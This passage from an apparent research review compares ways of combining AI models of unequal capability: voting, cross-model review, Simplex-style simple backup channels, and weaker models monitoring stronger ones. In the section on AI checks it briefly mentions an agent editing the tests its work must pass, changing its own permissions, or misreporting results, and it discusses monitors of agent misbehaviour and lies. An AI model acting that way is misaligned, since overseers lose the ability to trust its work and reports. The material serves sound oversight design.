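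The largest improvement came from weights that change with each question. In *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five small models judged whether a stored answer fitted a customer's query, with accuracies from 43% to 64%. A majority vote was right 60.2% of the time, less often than the best model, and a vote with fixed weights was right 59.6% of the time. A neural network that learned which models to trust on which queries, and how their judgments depend on one another, reached 70.7%.

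However, the network learned from tens of thousands of queries with known answers. When Hong, Jiang and colleagues trained it on only a tenth of the data, still more than 5,000 queries, its accuracy fell to 56.5%, below that of the majority vote. The network also receives a representation of the query, so some of its advantage may come from learning the task instead of learning which models to trust.

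### When the leader decides alone

The best weights can leave every decision to the leader, especially when the trailing models share errors. Suppose the leader is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two trailing models from other developers are each right 80% of the time. If all their errors are independent, the odds that the trailing models are right when they agree are 16 to 1, which outweighs the leader's 9 to 1, so together they can overrule it. If the trailing models' errors have a correlation of 0.46, the average that Chen found across developers on the mixed questions, their odds fall to 6.3 to 1. The best rule is then always to follow the leader, even if its errors are independent of theirs.

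A group like this may contain models from three lineages, but its output always matches the leader's. Similarly, in Chen's test with GPT-5-mini, the router chose the same model every time, although 15 were available. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it wastes compute on models whose answers change nothing. If the user added the other lineages in case the leader was untrustworthy, they provide no protection, because they cannot change any of its decisions.

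A model's share of the weight can also be a poor guide to its influence, which may be zero even when the share looks substantial. For one set of science questions, Komiyama and colleagues' best weights gave three models 41%, 27% and 26%, and two others about 5% between them. If each model answered once, any two of the first three could outvote all the others, so those three would have equal power and the other two could never change the result. When each model answers several times, those two can still decide a question on which the others are almost evenly divided.

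To find out whether the other lineages have any influence, a user can check whether any combination of answers would lead the group to reject the leader's answer. If none would, the user can give the trailing models more weight than accuracy alone would justify. In the example with a leader at 90%, equal votes would let the two trailing models overrule the leader whenever they agreed, but would lower the group's accuracy to about 87%. Whether protection against a bad leader is worth those three points depends on how likely the leader is to be untrustworthy, which the accuracy scores used to set the weights don't measure.

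## One AI model reviewing another across a capability gap

In a review, one model, the generator, answers first, and a second model, the reviewer, reads that answer and then keeps or corrects it. The reviewer's version is final. In a vote, by contrast, the models answer without seeing each other's answers. Unlike a vote, a review can produce a correct answer when both models would have been wrong by themselves. But it gives up the isolation that N-version programming tries to protect, because the reviewer reads any mistakes the generator made before giving its own answer.

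### Gain over the generator and gain over the stronger model

Researchers usually judge a reviewer by the gain over the generator, which is the accuracy of the final answers minus the accuracy of the generator working alone. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, also measure the gain over the stronger model, which is the accuracy of the final answers minus the accuracy of whichever of the two models does better alone.

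The gain over the generator can be positive while the gain over the stronger model is negative. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B is right 40.9% of the time. When Qwen3-8B reviews its answers, accuracy rises to about 74%, a 33.2-point gain over the generator. But Qwen3-8B is right 80.6% of the time when it answers alone, so the gain over the stronger model is −6.4 points. A user who already had Qwen3-8B would get more accurate answers by using it alone.

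When the stronger model reviews, the gain over the generator equals the capability gap plus the gain over the stronger model. Here the gap is 39.6 and the gain over the stronger model is −6.4, so the gain over the generator is 33.2. A wide gap therefore makes a review look good by the usual measure, gain over the generator, even if the reviewer only supplies answers it could have given alone. Zhang and Shrestha call this capability transfer, and they count a review as verification only if it beats the stronger model. When the weaker model reviews, the generator is the stronger model, so the two gains are the same.

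### Forty-eight pairs in both directions

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed 12 pairs in each of four domains: mathematics (2,500 problems), multiple-choice knowledge (2,500 questions), programming (832 tasks) and reasoning (901 questions). The models in each of the 48 pairs reviewed each other's solutions, giving 96 review directions. The researchers told the reviewer that the proposed solution might be right or wrong, and that it should keep a correct solution and repair an incorrect one. A program graded all the answers.

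Review beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of the 96 directions. One or two of those may be luck, since 96 comparisons of this kind would produce two or three false successes even if review made no difference. When the stronger model reviewed, the result beat the generator in 42 of 48 pairs but beat the stronger model in only one.

| Domain | Stronger reviews: gain over generator | Stronger reviews: gain over stronger model | Weaker reviews: gain over stronger model | Weaker reviews: pairs improved / harmed |
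|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +10.3 | −4.5 | −1.3 | 3 / 6 |
| Knowledge | +9.2 | −1.7 | +0.1 | 5 / 4 |
| Code | +2.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 | 0 / 8 |
| Reasoning | +8.0 | −2.7 | −1.1 | 0 / 4 |
| All | +7.6 | −3.1 | −1.6 | 8 / 22 |

For every 10 points of capability gap between the two models, the gain over using the stronger model alone was 1.8 points lower when the stronger model reviewed and 1.5 points lower when the weaker one did. On average, pairs did better when the stronger model answered first and the weaker one reviewed than in the reverse order, but both orders did worse than the stronger model alone.

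### Weaker models reviewing stronger ones

A weaker reviewer improved on the stronger model in 8 pairs, made no clear difference in 18 and made results worse in 22. Seven of the eight successes were among the 26 pairs less than 8 points apart, but results got worse in another 7 of those 26. Of the 13 pairs at least 14 points apart, 10 had worse results. In one of these, Llama-3.2-3B reviewed programs by Qwen3-8B and lowered their accuracy from about 42% to 30%.

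A weaker reviewer that beats the stronger model does so mainly by leaving correct answers alone. Among the close pairs, when only the generator had the right answer, the final answer was still right 92% of the time in the improved group and 72% in the harmed group. When the generator was wrong, reviewers in the two groups got their own right answers into the final result at similar rates, 23% in the improved group and 25% in the harmed group.

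### Anchoring on the first answer

In principle, the weaker model in every pair had something to offer. Its headroom, the share of questions that it got right and the stronger model got wrong, averaged 7.5 points. Headroom depends on the gap and on how often exactly one of the two models is right:

headroom = (share of questions exactly one model gets right − capability gap) / 2

On about 42% of the mathematics problems, exactly one of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B is right. The capability gap between them accounts for nearly all of these cases, so the headroom is only 1.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, two closely matched weak models, have 10.4 points of headroom on the same problems. Closely matched pairs therefore have the most to gain from a second opinion.

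Review removed most of this headroom. Even a perfect choice between the generator's original answer and the reviewed answer would beat the stronger model alone by only 0.6 points when the stronger model reviews, and by 2.8 points when the weaker one does.

The headroom disappears because of anchoring, in which a reviewer that reads another model's answer tends to follow it, even when it would have answered correctly alone. One of Zhang and Shrestha's problems asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do, and the largest below 1,000 is 31², or 961, so the answer is 11, the number of primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, answered 11. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's solution, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

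The reviewer's correct answer was often lost. On questions that only the reviewer got right when the models worked alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers were the generator's. On questions that only the generator got right alone, the final answer was right 76% of the time with the stronger reviewer and 85% with the weaker one.

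These losses explain why even a strong reviewer scores lower when reviewing than when answering alone. When the stronger model reviewed, it lost a correct answer of its own on 9.8% of all questions and kept a correct answer that only the generator had on 5.8%. Its changes on the remaining questions added a net 0.9 points, for a net loss of 3.1 points overall.

Zhang and Shrestha checked whether a second pass alone could cause these losses. They took 468 cases in mathematics where the reviewer had the right answer and the generator had a wrong one. The reviewer kept 467 of its right answers when it reviewed its own solutions, but only 306 when it read the generator's. They also told the reviewer to commit to its own answer before using the generator's solution. On the questions used for this test, it kept 55% of the answers that it had right and the generator had wrong, compared with 61% under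 the original instructions. The generator's solution was already in the reviewer's input, and the reviewer often committed to the generator's answer.

Groups also mislead models more easily than they correct them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed models the answers of several peers. Models abandoned correct answers much more often when all the peers were wrong, but peers who were all correct did much less to fix wrong answers. Asking the models to reason step by step or to reflect before revising did not reliably help.

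### Choosing between two independent answers

A user can get two independent answers with the same two calls and then choose between them. A vote between two models can't settle a disagreement, so Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier, or selector, for each pair of models. The selector uses measurements such as the length of each answer and the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. It estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the weaker model's answer only if its estimate for that answer is higher.

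The selector was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker one review. It was not clearly worse than review in any pair. It was also 1.2 points more accurate on average than the stronger model alone, clearly better in 19 of 48 pairs and clearly worse in none.

The improvement over the stronger model is still small for the price. The selector costs 1.9 times as much as one call to the stronger model and recovers only about 15% of the headroom. Review costs 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as that call, because the reviewer must read the generator's whole answer. But if writing a word costs four times as much as reading one, the selector is only slightly cheaper than review.

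Training the selector also requires questions with known answers. A simpler rule, which needs no training, picks the answer that received the higher probability from the model that wrote it. This rule scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. An outside judge model that read both answers scored 4.1 points above the stronger model alone, but it adds a third model to the system.

Reading both answers did not help the original reviewers as much. When the stronger model saw its own answer and the generator's together in a third call, it recovered many of its correct answers, but it still scored 4 to 5 points below the selector on questions that only one model had answered correctly on its own. The weaker model did even worse than in an ordinary review because it often returned to its own wrong answers.

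### Flagging an error without correcting it

A weaker model reviewing an answer may notice that it is wrong without being able to supply a better one. If the reviewer only accepts or rejects answers, it doesn't have to solve the problem, because the generator can try again after a rejection.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this arrangement with 37 open-weight models. They estimate its benefit from the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the generator is right with probability a, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, this share is

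at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then about 82% of the accepted answers are right. This share is higher than the generator's own accuracy whenever the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker much weaker than the generator can therefore still help, provided the generator can produce a right answer on another attempt. Zhang and Shrestha cite earlier work by Lifshitz and colleagues in which several weak checkers improved a stronger generator's results by choosing among its attempts.

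Lu and colleagues found that checkers helped most when they came from a different model family from the generator, and helped less the more their own solutions resembled the generator's. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. These findings favour using models from several families, but Lu and colleagues measured only the gain over the generator. In the example above, a checker that could answer 90% of the questions itself would be better used alone.

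Disagreement between models can flag errors with even less computation. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a second model on an answer without having it generate any text, and recorded the probability it gave each successive token (a word or part of a word). Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. A high value means the second model gave the answer's tokens low probabilities on average, so the answer may be wrong.

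The second model's surprise at an answer is scored by the chance that it is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average score was 0.73, compared with about 0.60 for the generator's own uncertainty. The capability gap made no detectable difference there, and models of the same size from different families matched much stronger ones. On TriviaQA, where models must recall or find a fact and write it out, stronger checkers did better. Pairs with large gaps averaged 0.78 and pairs with small gaps 0.59. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, showed no clear trend.

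Models of the same size can still differ in capability. The best same-size result that Gorbett and Jana highlight on MMLU was 0.90, for Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, which was 15 points less accurate. They did not test any checker weaker than the generator. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, with a gap of only one point, the signal scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A mistake that both models make is not surprising to the checker.

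Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two worked at least as well as perplexity on all the tests, and much better on GSM8K, where it scored 0.90 compared with 0.62. This takes more computation, but the result again supports getting the second answer independently. Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct scored only 0.51 to 0.60.

A correct warning helps only if it changes the answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a dedicated reviewer sent comments to the copy that wrote the answers. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

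The dedicated reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the group discussion. But its correct warnings changed the next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion, and the discussion solved more problems overall (89.2% to 85.2%). Ignoring warnings helped when they were mistaken. In those cases, the writer with a dedicated reviewer kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% in the discussion. All the copies were equally capable here, but this trade-off matters more when the reviewer is weaker, because more of its warnings are likely to be mistaken.

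### Reviews by frontier models

Zhang and Shrestha's models are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with two recent frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
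|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

No review setup scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's work, the score rose 18.1 points above GPT-5.5's unreviewed score but was still only two problems short of Claude Opus 4.7's own. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own work, so much of the benefit did not require a stronger reviewer.

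When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. It seems to have changed the drafts too readily, which is the opposite of anchoring. In one case it rewrote a program, replacing a working method with one that failed. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the reviewer always had to submit a complete program and could not run any code. The stronger model also helped more as the reviewer than as the writer, the reverse of the average result in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, although the difference between the two orders could be chance.

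Longer reasoning may weaken anchoring in frontier models. Zhang and Shrestha ran most of their tests with extended reasoning off. When they turned it on for Qwen3-8B as it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of the answers that it had right and Llama-3.1-8B had wrong, up from 77%. The final answers were still 2.8 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B's own, and Qwen3-8B still adopted wrong answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. When both models in a pair used extended reasoning, the three Qwen3 models tested each got 96% to 98% of the problems right, which left too little room for improvement to measure any benefit from review.

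Running code should also help the reviewer, because a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the generator's solution looks. But a reviewer can run the wrong program. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of its 300 reviews, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which could not show whether the original was wrong.

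Frontier models have become much better at finding errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found about 56%. The models scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. These figures account for missed bugs but not false alarms.

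In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. A Haiku review cost about 6% as much as an Opus review. Effort mattered more than the choice of model, since Haiku accepted 78% of the wrong changes at low effort.

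With so few changes, real differences between the models could have gone unnoticed, and all three models belong to one lineage. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the failing test may have checked something the original request did not require.

Strong and weak reviewers may differ more in how often they reject correct work than in how often they miss errors. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports one comparison in which Claude Opus rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku rejected 18.6%. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus rejected 2 of 35 correct changes at high effort and Haiku rejected 4. If one change in six is wrong, about the rate they found for Django, roughly two thirds of Opus's rejections would be justified, but fewer than half of Haiku's. These shares are rough because they rest on so few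 mistaken rejections. A mistaken rejection does little harm if it only leads to another test or a second look, but it can ruin good work if the weaker model can also rewrite the change.

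## Safety systems that pair a complex channel with a simpler one

In votes and reviews, a weaker model has the same job as a stronger one, which is to produce the right answer. Safety engineers also combine parts of unequal ability, which they call channels, but they often give them different jobs. A complex channel does the normal work, and a simpler one takes over or shuts the system down when something goes wrong.

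### Recovery blocks

The recovery block comes from a 1975 paper by Brian Randell's group at Newcastle, reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978). The paper covered mistakes left in a program's design as well as faulty hardware. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025), Randell calls the method backward recovery because the program returns to an earlier state before trying again.

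Suppose a program has to calculate a square root. It saves its current state, then runs the version its designers prefer, called the primary alternate. An acceptance test checks the result, for example by squaring it and comparing it with the original number. If the result passes, the program continues; otherwise it restores the saved state and runs the next alternate. When no alternates are left, it reports an error, according to lecture notes from the University of Pisa. Many systems also include a timer, according to Alsarraj's *Software Fault Tolerant* (2025), and the timer can catch a version that never finishes.

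Alsarraj describes the alternates as ranked from most to least efficient, so that performance declines gradually as versions fail. A weak alternate cannot outvote a strong one, because it runs only after every version ahead of it has failed the test. The scheme therefore depends on the test's accuracy. If the test passes a wrong result, no later version runs, and if it rejects a right one, a worse version replaces a better one. In the avionics experiment described earlier, voting first and using the test only when the vote gave no answer was usually more reliable.

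### The Simplex architecture

A program can restore a saved state after a bad calculation, but a flight controller can't undo a movement the aircraft has already made. It is also often impossible to tell whether a single control command is correct. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, designed the Simplex architecture for systems with these problems.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program, which must order items correctly and should preferably be fast. Suppose engineers can prove that bubble sort, a slow method, is correct, but cannot prove this for a complicated fast program. They give the fast program access to the list only through a small verified program, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them. The small program then reads through the list once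 to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. The restriction on changing items is essential because checking only the order would miss a program that drops or alters items, as Pike points out in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*.

In a control system, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine while a simple, carefully verified one stands by. The system checks whether the simple controller could recover from the state that each command would produce, without judging whether the command is the best one. If it could recover, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

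In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, Foo explains how designers decide when to switch to the simple controller. They start with the machine's limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Switching at a limit would be too late, like braking just before hitting a wall. Designers therefore look for a recovery region, a set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within all its limits and bring it back to its target.

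If linear equations describe the machine well enough, designers can calculate such a region. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The states below a given value of this function form an ellipsoid, and a machine that starts inside it stays inside. Designers choose the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits and switch to the simple controller at its edge. Systems such as chemical plants usually have no precise model, so designers may have to find the region by experiment.

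Sha's group demonstrated this with a pendulum that software had to keep upright. People could submit their own control programs over the web, including faulty ones, and the simple controller took over before the pendulum fell. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) applied Simplex to a laboratory's model cars, which had sometimes collided. Afterwards, the vision system reported the cars' locations correctly at least 99% of the time, and cars stopped when their location was uncertain.

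Simplex also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch. The simple controller must run on time and keep working under every kind of fault the designers have assumed.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Sha also argued that splitting a budget among several equally complex versions can make a system less reliable. He used a formula for the probability that a program runs without failure for a time t:

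R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the reasoning behind the formula. Complex programs are harder to make reliable, and the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first. Because budgets are finite, three teams each get only a third of the effort.

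Suppose one version built with the whole budget is 90.5% reliable, and three versions built with a third of the effort each are only 74.1% reliable individually. A majority vote among the three is 83.3% reliable even if they fail independently, so the single version is better. According to Foo's slides, the single version is better nearly all the time under this model.

However, the same formula favours voting once the single version is more than about 95.6% reliable, provided the three versions fail independently. For very reliable programs, cutting the effort to a third roughly triples the failure rate, so the vote must reduce the average version's failures more than threefold to beat a single version that gets all the effort. Voting reduced them 19-fold in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but only 2.1-fold to 4.9-fold in the four most reliable conditions of the other dataset discussed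 earlier. Sha's model alone therefore doesn't settle whether one good version is better than several ordinary ones.

In the model, a simple backup improves reliability more than a second full program does. If the project splits the same budget equally between the full program and a backup one-tenth as complex, the full program is 81.9% reliable and the backup 98.0%. If they fail independently and a perfect test decides when to switch, the pair is 99.6% reliable. Two full programs under the same conditions would reach 96.7%.

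Sha acknowledged that independent failures and perfect tests are hard to achieve. The 99.6% figure also applies only to functions the backup can perform. In this example, the full program fails on about 18% of runs, and users then lose the functions the backup lacks.

### Backups on the Boeing 777 and at Sizewell B

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the idea behind Simplex. Its flight control system has two controllers at the application level. The normal one, written for the 777, optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

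The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a simpler backup for shutting down its reactor. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the plan at the design stage was for a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to protect against the "less unlikely" ones. Either system can shut down the reactor.

The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) say in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that nobody thought it plausible to claim that software of this size was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hardwired and does much less, so its designers might plausibly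 have claimed that it had no design faults.

Engineers may hold the less capable part of such a system to the stricter standard. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines under which a system can reach the highest assurance level, A, by combining a main channel at level C with a monitor at level A. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, saw strong potential in a similar arrangement for a proposed small reactor, with a hardwired backup in safety class 1 and the main protection system in class 2. However, a simple backup is not necessarily independent. ONR's unresolved issues for another reactor design, the UK EPR, included the need to demonstrate that the non-computerised safety system was diverse from the computer-based ones.

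### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby showed how much a simple backup can add to a complex channel. Let A be the complex channel and p_A the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let B be the simple channel and p_B the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If either channel alone can make the system safe, then

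probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby allow for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. When A fails, the demand was probably hard, which in Eckhardt and Lee's theory makes another program more likely to have failed too. But a hard demand cannot introduce a fault into B, because any fault in B was there before the demand arrived.

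If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This figure averages over a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system may fail as often as 1 demand in 1,000.

A 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect is a much stronger claim than a failure rate of 1 in 100. If B failed on 1 demand in 100, including every demand on which A failed, the system would fail on 1 demand in 1,000, the same rate as A alone. Pike asks whether monitoring one program with another also depends on their failures being independent. It does not when the monitor may be perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby need only two numbers, whereas most pairs of programs also require a covariance.

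The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system has a safe state, and either channel can bring it there without much shared machinery.
- Hardware failures are rare enough to leave out of the calculation.
- Perfection means meeting the system's real safety needs. A program that matches a mistaken specification exactly can still be imperfect.
- The two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors estimate them, and a doubt about the requirements may raise both estimates at once.

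To account for the last problem, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that some shared cause makes both channels fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the result in the example to about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels cannot bring the bound below C. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000.

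The estimate of p_B rests on evidence such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification and final tests that produce no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. A single failure in those tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the whole channel.

### Faults in what the simple channel monitors

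Even a perfect monitor can cause harm if its designers choose the wrong thing to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 did exactly what its specification required. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed. But the aircraft was stalling, and the roll rates were real. The system reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

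Designers can also weaken a simple channel by making it depend on the complex one. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers that moved fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. A simpler device monitored the fuel levels separately, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

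False alarms matter most when stopping is dangerous or expensive. A modest claim of perfection is enough for a monitor whose false alarms only send pilots to a checklist, but a monitor whose false alarms can blank the displays in an emergency has to meet a far higher standard.

### Weaker because simpler, or weaker because behind

The secondary system at Sizewell B is easier to verify than the primary one because its designers left functions out. A trailing AI model is less capable because its developer is behind, or because the model is smaller and cheaper. It is still a large neural network that accepts almost any text, and nobody can prove how it will behave on every input. Foo's slides put neural networks on the complex side of Simplex because such networks are difficult to verify.

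A trailing model that has already made mistakes on the task is certainly imperfect. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, p_B, the probability that the second channel is imperfect, is therefore 1, and the bound equals p_A, the leader's own failure rate. Adding the trailing model may still prevent many failures, but the only way to find out is to measure how often both models fail on the same inputs.

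The 747's control laws had over 25 years of use in one well-defined task. People have used an older AI model for longer than a newer one and know more about its faults, but a model that has led the field for a few months has a much shorter record than the control laws, covering a much wider range of tasks. That record can support an estimate of how often the model fails, but not a claim that it never will.

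AI systems also don't always have a known safe state. A coding agent's proposed change or a payment can usually wait. But refusing to answer an urgent medical question may cause harm, and an agent that stops halfway through repairing a computer network may leave the network worse than before.

Even a less capable model can be useful as an alarm where stopping is safe. Bishop compares a vote of three programs with a pair that takes a safe action whenever the two disagree. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, the vote has a 97% chance of masking every fault and the pair has a 99% chance of being safe. With AI models, however, stops would be frequent. Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, with independent errors, would disagree on 32%.

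### AI checks that resemble the simple channel

Some checks on AI models are much simpler than the models themselves. A proof checker, for example, is a program that confirms each step of a formal proof follows from accepted rules. Finding the proof may take a very capable model, but checking it requires no mathematical insight. The checker's rules can be few enough for experts to examine closely, so it comes nearest of any AI check to Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel. But it also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

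Software tests are closer to the acceptance test in a recovery block. A test compares a program's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones, but it shows nothing directly about other inputs. In the Django experiment described earlier, all of the changes had passed a standard set of tests, but the researchers classed more than half of them as wrong.

Fixed permission rules limit a model's actions without anyone having to judge its answers. A rule might prevent an agent from deleting files outside one folder or from spending more than a set amount. Sha's verified sorting program uses the same method by letting the fast program move items but not change them. He also gives the example of a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the system has to remain safe. The pump can cap the hourly dose however often the patient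 presses the button.

All three kinds of check need the separation that Simplex requires. If a coding agent can edit the tests that its work must pass, or change its own permissions, a fault in the complex part can disable the simple one. There is a similar weakness if the user learns the test results only from the agent, because an inaccurate report can hide a failure. Running the tests outside the agent's control and sending the results directly to the user avoids this weakness.

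Proof checkers, tests and permission rules can also provide evidence to an AI model that judges another model's conduct, but each covers only what someone has expressed as an exact rule. A limit of $1,000 per payment holds whether or not an agent is honest, but it does not detect ten harmful payments of $900, or a lie to the user about what they were for.

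## Whether a weaker AI from another lineage can oversee a stronger one

No exact rule can detect every lie or harmful act, so monitoring a capable model depends partly on an overseer, another model that judges its conduct. An overseer from the same lineage will be about as capable as the model it oversees but may have the same faults. A weaker model from another lineage probably shares fewer of those faults, but it may not understand what the stronger model is doing.

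The best argument for choosing a monitor from the same lineage is that a close relative understands the stronger model better. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a monitor needs to understand how the reasoning leads to the model's answers, and the error in its understanding is called the information gap. The smaller the gap, the closer the monitor is guaranteed to perform to the best possible monitor. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, but it might still fail to report what it finds in its reasoning.

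More capable monitors also seem to work better. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), monitors questioned AI agents about what they were doing. Misbehaviour fell by 27.2 percentage points when the monitor scored higher than the agent on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by 13.3 points when it scored lower. The plausible ranges overlap (11 to 44 points and 4 to 24), and the monitors asked different questions at different rates, so capability may not explain the difference. Misbehaviour still fell in all six pairings with a weaker monitor.

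Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, argue for an overseer from another model family. Because it was trained differently and on different data, they expect it to flag reasoning that the first model would accept. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, warn that people may come to rely on AI overseers just as models' mistakes become more alike, leaving kinds of error that no model detects.

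### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. For questions with two possible answers, the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5. For questions with more than two possible answers, the measure also depends on which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

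Nine AI judges then marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is partly because capable models resemble capable judges, but after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would have made.

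Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found a similar preference within four families of open-weight models (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026). Judges from every family compared the same pairs of answers, and no judge assessed its own answers. Each family's answers did better with the judge from that family than with the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges also found text from their own family more predictable. Adjusting for this predictability shrank the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of the preference.

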